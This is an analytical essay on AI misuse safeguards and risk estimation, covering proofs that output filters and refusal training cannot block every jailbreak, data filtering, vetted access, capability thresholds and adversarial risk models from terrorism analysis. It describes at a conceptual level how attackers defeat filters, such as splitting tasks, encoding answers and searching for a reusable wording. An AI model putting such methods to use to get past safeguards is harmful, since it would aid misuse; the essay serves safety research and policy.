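Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a mathematical definition of harmful advice, which Dalrymple and colleagues use as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the definition would need a very detailed world model. A ban on advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid this, but nobody can yet extract a model's beliefs reliably. People also disagree about borderline cases. Misuse adds another difficulty, because the same answer may help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and no definition based on the text alone could distinguish between them.

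Harmless answers can also add up to something harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter which judges each conversation separately cannot rule this out, because it has no information about how the user will combine the answers. In principle, even a filter that allows only two different answers could eventually leak anything. In practice, the attacker has to know how to divide up the task and reassemble the results, which is a serious obstacle for the novices in Clymer and colleagues' risk model but a much smaller one for experts.

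*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a limit on the expected amount of forbidden information that a user can gain over a series of exchanges. To enforce it, the system randomly returns blank answers, with a probability that depends on how much the real answer might reveal. The limit works like a risk budget, and it is guaranteed to hold against anyone who can ask only a fixed number of questions. But legitimate users would also receive blank answers, and an attacker with several accounts could ask more questions than the guarantee allows for.

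### Theoretical limits on safeguards

Glukhov and colleagues base another result on Rice's theorem, which establishes that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A filter therefore can't sort all the code that a model might write into malicious and harmless programs without making a mistake. The theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though Glukhov and colleagues note that detecting malware is also hard on real ones. A filter could still avoid missing any malicious program by blocking all code that it cannot prove harmless, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, but it would also block many harmless programs.

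Their next result concerns filters that check only the model's answers. It assumes that the model can rewrite an answer in any form the user asks for and that the user can recover the original. Any innocent-looking text could then be a forbidden answer in disguise, so a filter that required certainty would have to block either everything or nothing. The theorem doesn't cover filters that also check the user's request, although these still have the problem with programs. Glukhov and colleagues also didn't consider filters that monitor a model's internal activity, which developers can use.

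*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends the case to filters on requests as well as answers. Its proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. They apply to filters outside the model that have no access to its inner workings.

Refusal training changes the model itself, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, identify a different limit there. They treat the model's behaviour as a mixture of a bad component, P₋, and a good one, P₊:

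P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the user types anything. Training can make α tiny, but each sentence of a suitable prompt can shift the weight back towards the bad component. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad component's, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

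where β measures how easily the two components can be told apart. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so even a huge reduction in α makes little difference. Experiments on Meta's Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With β at 10 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives 2.4 sentences at the lower end of the range for log(1/α) and 3.6 at the upper end. The bad component is about 160,000 times rarer at the upper end, yet the prompt needs only about one more sentence. Generating 100 answers and showing the user the best-behaved one would add another half a sentence.

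The proof assumes that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the model's weights do not change during use. It does not account for separate filters that might block the model's output. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness, with a specially trained model standing in for the bad component, so they are weak evidence about weapons knowledge. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could protect a well-trained model, at least in theory.

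These results count against any promise that refusal training or filters will stop every attack. They do not show how often real attackers will succeed, so they do little to weaken the case for a risk budget. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also requires α to be above zero, so it would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely instead of making it rare.

### Removing the hazard

Chemical engineers try to remove hazards before they guard against them, an approach they call inherently safer design. The British engineer Trevor Kletz argued in the 1970s that a plant cannot leak a substance it doesn't contain, so its designers should use less of a dangerous chemical or replace it with a safer one. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

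*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or numerical weights. A keyword search first flagged documents that might contain dangerous knowledge. The stricter version of the filter removed all of them, 8 to 9% of all documents. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

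The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They had to be careful with the test because anyone could score 46% on the original multiple-choice version by always picking the longest answer.

The advantage was greatest when someone tried to put the knowledge back. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Further training usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That training took only about 17 hours on two chips, however, so the computing required would not hold up a determined attacker for long. Getting good training material may be a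 bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests that the researchers borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics. However, none of their defences held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers argue that a model adds little in such cases if the attacker could read the same material directly.

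Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than at removing willingness to do harm. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn a general tendency from almost anywhere in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

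The experiment used small models and harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, so it does not show that filtering would work as well on the most capable systems. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers already do some basic filtering. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The paper also asks whether a model could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless data.

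Removal also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as people who study dangerous viruses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to reduce this loss. Training concentrates the dangerous knowledge in one set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. A single training run produces a full version for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. So far, researchers have tried this only on models with up to 254 million parameters, removing knowledge of Spanish, or knowledge of biology learned from Wikipedia.

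Removal is harder in cybersecurity, because repairing a program and attacking it both begin with finding its weaknesses. A model that could not find them would be of little use to defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit such closely linked abilities. Removal is therefore most promising for biology, where a single failure might also do the most lasting damage.

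### Limiting access to vetted users

If a developer cannot remove an ability without making the model much less useful, it can restrict who uses that ability. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with different permissions for trusted and untrusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model trained without dangerous knowledge could look it up in a database when a trusted user asks. In 2026, developers began limiting their models' strongest cyber capabilities to vetted users.

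Vetting takes time, and it can exclude people with good reasons to want access, such as volunteers who maintain free software or security staff at a small hospital. Those excluded may then have to defend their systems with weaker tools than a large company has. The developer also has to judge whom to trust, often from little more than an employer's name and a stated purpose.

Attackers will still get control of some vetted accounts, through theft, a false identity or a dishonest employee. Suppose this happens to one account in 1,000 each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 10% with 100 vetted users and over 99% with 5,000. Vetting therefore can't guarantee that attackers are kept out, except perhaps when the group is very small. It fits better into a risk budget, where it reduces the number of attackers who can use the model's full abilities.

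The protection also depends on how the developer separates vetted users from the public. If everyone uses the same model and only a filter restricts the public, a jailbreak can give an outsider the abilities reserved for vetted users. Separate models would prevent that, but the developer would then have to prevent theft of the more capable one.

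## The case against relying on numerical risk targets

Risk budgets and guarantees both require someone to state a limit and show that a model stays within it. Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet do this for AI. A figure such as one in a million looks like the result of long measurement, and people who know the aviation figures may assume that the AI figure rests on similar records. If the AI figure is several guesses multiplied together, it makes a decision look better supported than it is.

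Risk estimates are also easy to skew. Suppose an estimate of expected harm is the product of four uncertain inputs and comes out at ten times the limit. An analyst under pressure to approve the release could halve each input, and each change might look reasonable. The estimate would fall by a factor of 16, to below the limit. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to recheck only the results they dislike.

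In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add that a single score hides uncertainty. It can be most misleading when people use it to compare very different risks or decide where to spend money.

### Who chooses the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object less to numerical targets than to the people who choose them. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and their paper is mainly about military uses of AI. They base their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who asked how much risk society accepts. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists' role ends once they have quantified a risk, and the public decides whether to accept it.

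Even deciding how to count harm involves a political choice. Starr described one scale on which a year of disability for one person is worse than a day for each of 365 people, because each further day harms the person more than the last. On another scale, which simply adds up the days, the two are equal. Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces relied too much on simple totals, while democracies used a mixture of both scales.

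Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both estimating the risk and deciding how much of it is acceptable. They also accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", or using the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. Their main example is the safety case. Traditionally, a limit is set first, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. In the version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework that they criticised in early 2025, the company used a safety case to help set its target for how robust the safeguards should be. A target set this way can drift towards what the safeguards already achieve.

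They point to Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. At level 1, the lowest, the equipment may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed. At level 4, it may fail no more than 0.01% of the time. Gray Swan's figures for chemical-weapons requests, 1.4% and 5.7% per attempt, would both fall within level 1. But this comparison makes the safeguards look more reliable than they are, because people deliberately search for requests that get past them, and shutdown systems don't face that kind of search.

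Khlaaf and Myers West also reject certifying a model as safe in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular design for particular conditions, and no test covers every vehicle in every environment. A limit for a language model would likewise have to specify the use and the harm it covers.

Khlaaf and Myers West are somewhat generous in describing American safety limits as largely the result of broad democratic deliberation. Appointed commissioners adopted the nuclear safety goals, and British aviation regulators simply assumed that an airplane had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. Still, public bodies made those choices, and the NRC set a limit ten times stricter than many in the industry had asked for. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives, courts and civil society to help set numerical limits for AI, including the number of deaths that society would accept. Their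 argument therefore counts only against numerical limits that companies set for themselves.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the calculations themselves. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that many accidents in complex systems result from interactions between parts that all work as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, probably crashed in 1999 because its sensors registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers could have known the exact failure rates of the legs, sensors and computer and still missed this danger.

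Misuse safeguards could fail in the same way. A developer might exempt vetted security companies from a filter and ban accounts based only on the requests that the filter blocks. Both parts would work as designed, but if someone stole a vetted account and misused it, the filter would block nothing and so the system would not ban the account.

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts map which people and programs control each part of a system, work out when the actions of those people and programs would be dangerous, and look for what could cause those actions. The analysis produces design requirements instead of probabilities. In the invented case, one requirement might be that the banning system also count suspicious requests from exempt accounts.

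Her objection is strongest against estimates built from the failure rates of separate parts, and weaker against a limit on the final harm, which applies however the harm comes about. Touzet and colleagues list her method among the tools analysts could use to build AI risk scenarios before estimating how likely each one is. That would catch some interactions, but only those the analysts had thought of.

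### Failures that nobody has listed

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026 after a workshop with 22 experts, examines this difficulty in detail. Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify the main ways a system may fail before they calculate anything. This assumption holds fairly well for a reactor, which has known components and a limited range of operating conditions. A general-purpose AI model has no such limits, because people can use it for tasks its developers never considered, and its abilities may grow quickly.

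Analysts have to choose a few scenarios to model. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they omit the harm from scenarios that nobody modelled. Adding detail to the chosen scenarios does not account for that harm, and it may make the estimates look more accurate than they are if the extra inputs are also guesses.

Another problem is that most risk models treat their inputs as independent. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. In practice, an AI model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts think the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If they could be right about one step and wrong about another, independently, the average chance of completing the attack is

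30% × 30% × 30% = 2.7%

But if one underlying ability determines all three steps, the chance is either 0.1% or 12.5%, and the average is 6.3%. The experts gave the same answers about each step, yet the estimated risk more than doubles.

Nobody can check an AI risk model's final figure against a long record of outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Researchers can test individual parts of a risk model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. They can also find out which inputs most affect the total. These checks may expose flaws in a risk model, but they can't show that its final figure is accurate.

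SaferAI's researchers used language models in place of human experts for eight of their nine kinds of cyberattack. The paper warns that this substitution adds a problem of circularity, because the systems producing the estimates are built in much the same way as the systems being assessed.

The paper nevertheless supports more quantitative modelling, with several competing risk models instead of one. Two models may give different totals for the damage but both show that identity checks would prevent more of it than faster patching. A developer could act on that ranking without trusting either total. Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires much stronger evidence, including cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the harm.

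### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers use capability thresholds instead of a limit on the probability of harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version that took effect in July, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two general levels, High and Critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies them to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. A forum summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes what each level triggers.

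| Developer | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, continued red-teaming, and protection against theft |
| Anthropic | The model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
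| OpenAI, High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Security controls and, for biology and cybersecurity, misuse safeguards before public release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model could create unprecedented routes to severe harm | Not yet specified in the 2025 framework |

OpenAI has since changed its approach. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was revising the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) described new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

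Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test whether a model solves certain problems without guessing how many terrorists there are. But the same capability can pose very different risks. If the number of people attempting an attack tripled, the expected harm would roughly triple while the model's test scores stayed the same. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for leaving out such factors, which makes it hard to show that the safeguards they trigger are strong enough.

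Developers also apply the thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta uses some of them to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use them to trigger increasingly strict safeguards. Developers generally judge each kind of risk separately and do not explain how they would add the risks up. A model could therefore stay within the threshold for every kind of risk, including biology and cybersecurity, and still pose a total risk that nobody had agreed to accept.

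A capability figure is no easier for outsiders to verify than a risk figure. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

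### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond a chosen baseline. This is reasonable up to a point, because withholding a new model prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from another. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

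If the baseline includes every model already on the market, it rises with each release. Suppose a limit allows each new model to add up to ten expected deaths a year, and twenty models each add nine. All twenty pass, although together they add 180 expected deaths a year. If the baseline were a world without AI, the second model would exceed the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem. The NRC guards against a similar problem by requiring nuclear operators to track the cumulative effect of small changes.

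European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall. Their baseline should therefore stay level or improve. An AI developer that allows its model to pose slightly more risk than its competitors' models makes the baseline less safe.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons compares the model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model also avoids the problem, by comparing the safeguarded assistant with no assistant at all.

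Anthropic has become less willing to promise a fixed level of safety for its models. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

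Anthropic's argument explains why one company might not be able to keep a strict limit on its own. It also illustrates Khlaaf and Myers West's concern, since a company that sets its own limit can abandon it when competition makes it hard to keep. Every developer can point to the others' models as a reason to release its own, but a regulator with authority over all of them could limit the total risk. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.

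### What the European code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires signatories with the most advanced models to decide in advance what would make each severe risk acceptable, but it does not set a numerical limit itself. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a risk does not meet the developer's criteria, the developer must add safeguards and assess it again, or else halt the release or withdraw the model. A developer that goes ahead with a release must explain why in a report.

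The code does not set a maximum probability of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer may express its risk estimate as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what this means.

The code is more specific about uncertainty. It requires a safety margin, which must allow for three kinds of error:

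- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessors may have failed to bring out its full abilities.
- Attackers may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

For example, a developer whose limit was a model that solved 50% of a set of dangerous tasks might act when a model solved 35%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' capability thresholds often lack such a margin. The code addresses false precision better than a number alone would, but it largely lets companies choose their own limits, which Khlaaf and Myers West oppose.

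### The probability inside a capability threshold

Supporters of numerical limits reply that developers cannot avoid judging probabilities. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work to point out that a capability threshold can include an implicit decision about how much risk to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues would make that decision openly by first setting a limit on risk, then using it to choose the capability thresholds.

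Anthropic's wording leaves a threshold implicit. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 1% a year, somebody would have to decide whether an increase to 1.1% was significant, or whether it would have to reach 2%. OpenAI made a similar judgement in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Nobody can rule that out with complete certainty, so OpenAI must have had some idea of how much doubt was too much.

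Severity limits can hide the same decision. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The law defines the harm precisely, but a "material" risk could have a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

Stating a probability would not make it accurate. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very wide range instead of giving a clear line, and they recommend safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. But a committee that approves a model because its risk seems low may be relying on unstated guesses that are just as weak.

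Another reply is that a numerical limit can be combined with fixed rules. Touzet and colleagues want both, as in aviation and nuclear power. The rules limit the damage from a bad risk estimate, because a required safeguard stays in place even if an analyst halves every input to the estimate.

Incomplete lists of failures are a more serious problem for numerical targets, and neither reply solves it. The alternatives share this problem. A company can set capability thresholds only for dangers it has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing partly on Leveson's work, warn that a safety case may also create a false sense of safety when risks are numerous or hard to model.

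An incomplete risk estimate can provide stronger evidence against releasing a model than for releasing it. If the total risk from the modelled scenarios already exceeds the limit, and their inputs are sound, the developer should not release the model, because the missing scenarios can only add to the total. If the total is below the limit, the developer has learned much less, because the unmodelled scenarios might account for most of the risk.

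## Whether a failure probability means anything against an attacker who adapts

A developer could list every route to harm and still misjudge the risk, because attackers choose which route to take. A valve doesn't change how it fails in response to inspection, but an attacker looks for requests on which a safeguard fails, so a failure rate from a test may have little to do with how often attacks succeed.

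Risk analysts were debating how to use failure probabilities for terrorism long before chatbots needed safeguards. Some conclude that a failure probability is the wrong measure of a defence against people. Others still find it useful, provided the analyst states the assumptions made about the attacker.

### Averages and searches

Suppose filter A lets through 1% of harmful requests at random, however they are worded, while filter B lets through every request that uses one particular wording in a thousand and blocks all others. In tests with randomly worded requests, B will fail a tenth as often as A. But an attacker who needs 100 answers will find B much easier to beat, because once they find the wording that works, they can reuse it for every request.

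| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on random requests | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average attempts the first attacker needs for 100 answers | 10,000 | About 1,100 |
| Average attempts for someone who has heard which wording works | 10,000 | 100 |

An attacker needs about 100 attempts to get each answer past filter A. With filter B, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to find the wording that works, then uses it for everything else. Getting past filter A leaves about 9,900 refused requests for the developer to notice, while an attacker who has already heard about filter B's blind spot leaves none.

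Attackers can also learn from refusals. A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 settings, so a thief who tries them in order needs about 500 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 30. The simple formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for this kind of learning.

Developers nevertheless publish averages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, the company's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in a deliberately difficult test set, and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. Such figures help OpenAI compare versions of its monitor, but they do not give an attacker's chance of success, because attackers do not draw their requests from the test set.

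A developer could instead estimate the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. It would have to predict what attackers will try and when they will give up, which is also the hard part of estimating terrorism risk.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which of thousands of possible targets to protect. National laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, the method that engineers had developed for reactors. Analysts commonly used a short version of it:

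risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the resulting loss. An attack success rate for a language model is an estimate of vulnerability.

Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence can rank risks in the wrong order, as Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. One reason is that the formula ignores correlations between them. Suppose terrorists are equally likely to attack a concert hall or an office building. Half the time the hall holds 1,000 people and its doors are open, so an attack would have a 90% chance of succeeding. The other half it is empty and locked, and an attack would have a 10% chance. On average the hall holds 500 people and has a vulnerability of 50%. The office always holds 500 people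 and has a vulnerability of 60%. Multiplying these averages ranks the office as the greater risk, at 300 to the hall's 250, but the hall's risk is actually 450 because it is most vulnerable when it is full.

| | Expected deaths per attack |
|---|---|
| Office | 60% × 500 = 300 |
| Hall, using the averages | 50% × 500 = 250 |
| Hall, attacked at a random time | Half of 90% × 1,000 = 450 |
| Hall, attacked during a concert | 90% × 1,000 = 900 |

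An analyst who multiplied the averages would protect the office first, but the hall is the more dangerous target even if terrorists attack at random. If they use the concert programme to time their attack, the hall is three times as dangerous. A safeguard's low average failure rate would be misleading in the same way if the safeguard failed mostly on the most harmful requests.

Cox also objected that risks calculated with the formula do not add up properly, that the scores do not show how best to spend a budget, and that the three inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and picks the one that leaves the attacker with the worst options. In the example, guards at the office would achieve nothing, because the attacker would go to the concert. Guards at the hall would help until they had reduced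 the expected deaths from an attack there to 300. After that, the defender would have to protect both buildings.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Dozens of experts had estimated the probability of each step in an attack, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target. The department then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work.

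In the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the reviewers described mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. In a shorter journal commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five of the reviewers objected that the experts had treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures.

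Parnell and colleagues used the September 11 attacks to illustrate the problem. Experts using the department's method would have assigned small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and aircraft as its weapon. Multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and officials would have dismissed the risk.

If terrorists could choose among 100 combinations of target and weapon, and experts thought them equally likely, each would have a probability of 1%. The risk from any one combination would look small, but the 100 risks would still add up to the full expected loss from an attack. The 1% figure would therefore mislead only people who look at one scenario at a time or protect only the targets ranked highest.

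The committee suggested three alternatives that use terrorists' goals to calculate what they would do, instead of asking experts how likely each choice is. In one, the defender invests in visible protection, the attacker responds, and the defender then deals with the attack using whatever it has bought. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt the recommendations it found credible, substantiated and actionable, but it disputed the committee's rejection of attack probabilities.

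Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended using such probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They regard a probability as a measure of belief, and point out that intelligence analysts already express beliefs about enemies, usually in vaguer terms. In 1951, American analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but his readers at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80%.

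Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They would estimate the probability of each attack given the current defences, then estimate it again whenever the defences change. For example, equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles might discourage terrorists from using those missiles. But analysts can rarely find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans, so Ezell and colleagues suggest showing officials the estimates from before and after the change side by side. They also defend event trees as a way to sort a huge number of possible attacks, and think that no single method is enough.

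### Attackers who know more than the defender

Cox and Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) that a risk estimate can change the risk. If terrorists learn how the defender has ranked five possible attacks, they may avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are hard to carry out. They would then choose the middle one, and any other ranking the experts produced would be wrong for the same reason, because terrorists would change their plans in response to it.

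Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can still do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each of them to 200,000. Experts would predict that the attacker will choose B, so the defender would spend everything on defending against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't.

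| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker always chooses B | Expected deaths if the attacker researches B first |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The experts estimated the probabilities of success correctly but still gave bad advice, because they predicted the attacker's choice from what they themselves knew. People attacking a chatbot can easily do this kind of research, because they can try a jailbreak in private and see at once whether it works, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm.

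Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two kinds of attack by two kinds of attacker:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier than attack A for both groups, and A looks easier in the bottom row only because the skilled attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will think A is the greater danger. If the defender then strengthens its protection against A and pushes everyone towards B, the share of attacks that succeed will roughly double within each group. A developer could make the same mistake if experts had mostly attacked its biology filter and beginners its cybersecurity filter. Its records might make the biology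 filter look weaker even if it were harder for everyone to beat.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst case, across everything the attacker might know. They also want more spending on resilience, so that systems such as power grids keep working after an attack nobody predicted.

Ezell and colleagues disagree with Brown and Cox less than their papers' titles suggest. Ezell and colleagues would revise their probabilities after every new defence, and Brown and Cox do not claim that it is impossible to model what an attacker knows. Neither group would apply a failure rate from one set of attackers to another without adjusting it. Ezell and colleagues' approach works better for frequent attacks than for rare ones. A developer that introduces a new cybersecurity filter can observe how thousands of users respond and correct its estimates within weeks, although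 it will miss the jailbreaks that no filter flags. Nobody has comparable data on attempts to start a pandemic.

### Fixing the attacker in advance

For security, nuclear regulators mostly rely on the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must resist, rather than on estimates of how likely an attack is. The American version (10 CFR 73.1) includes well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to kill or die and who may work in several teams, have help from an insider and use vehicle bombs. It also covers cyberattacks. The public text omits details such as the number of attackers. A mock attack force tests each plant's guards at least once every three years.

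The guards have to stop that force whether an attack is expected once in ten years or once in ten thousand. This requirement is close to what Brown and Cox want, because it depends on what attackers could do, not on what an expert thinks they will do.

Judgements about likelihood still affect which threats nuclear plants must defend against. Regulators cannot require guards to stop every imaginable attack, and American plants do not have to defend against an enemy state. Cost can also affect the choice. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticised how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its design basis threat. The commission had dropped some of its staff's proposals after hearing from the industry, which made it look as if the threat depended on what companies thought they could reasonably defend against. Critics of AI developers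 have the same worry about companies setting their own safeguard targets.

A design basis threat for a language model might be a team of three experienced jailbreakers with a month to work and $50,000 to spend on computing. A developer would hire such a team, and could release the model only if the team failed. However, anyone with an account can practise on a chatbot every day, which real attackers cannot do against a nuclear plant's guards. A team that finds a universal jailbreak can also publish it for others to use, whereas breaking into a plant does not let everyone else in.

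### Measuring the work needed to break a safeguard

Once a developer has described the attacker, it can measure how much work that attacker would need to do to defeat the safeguard. Manufacturers of safes already sell their products on this basis. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work by testers with ordinary tools. The rating does not estimate the probability that a burglar will open the safe.

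AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection and to developers' work to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

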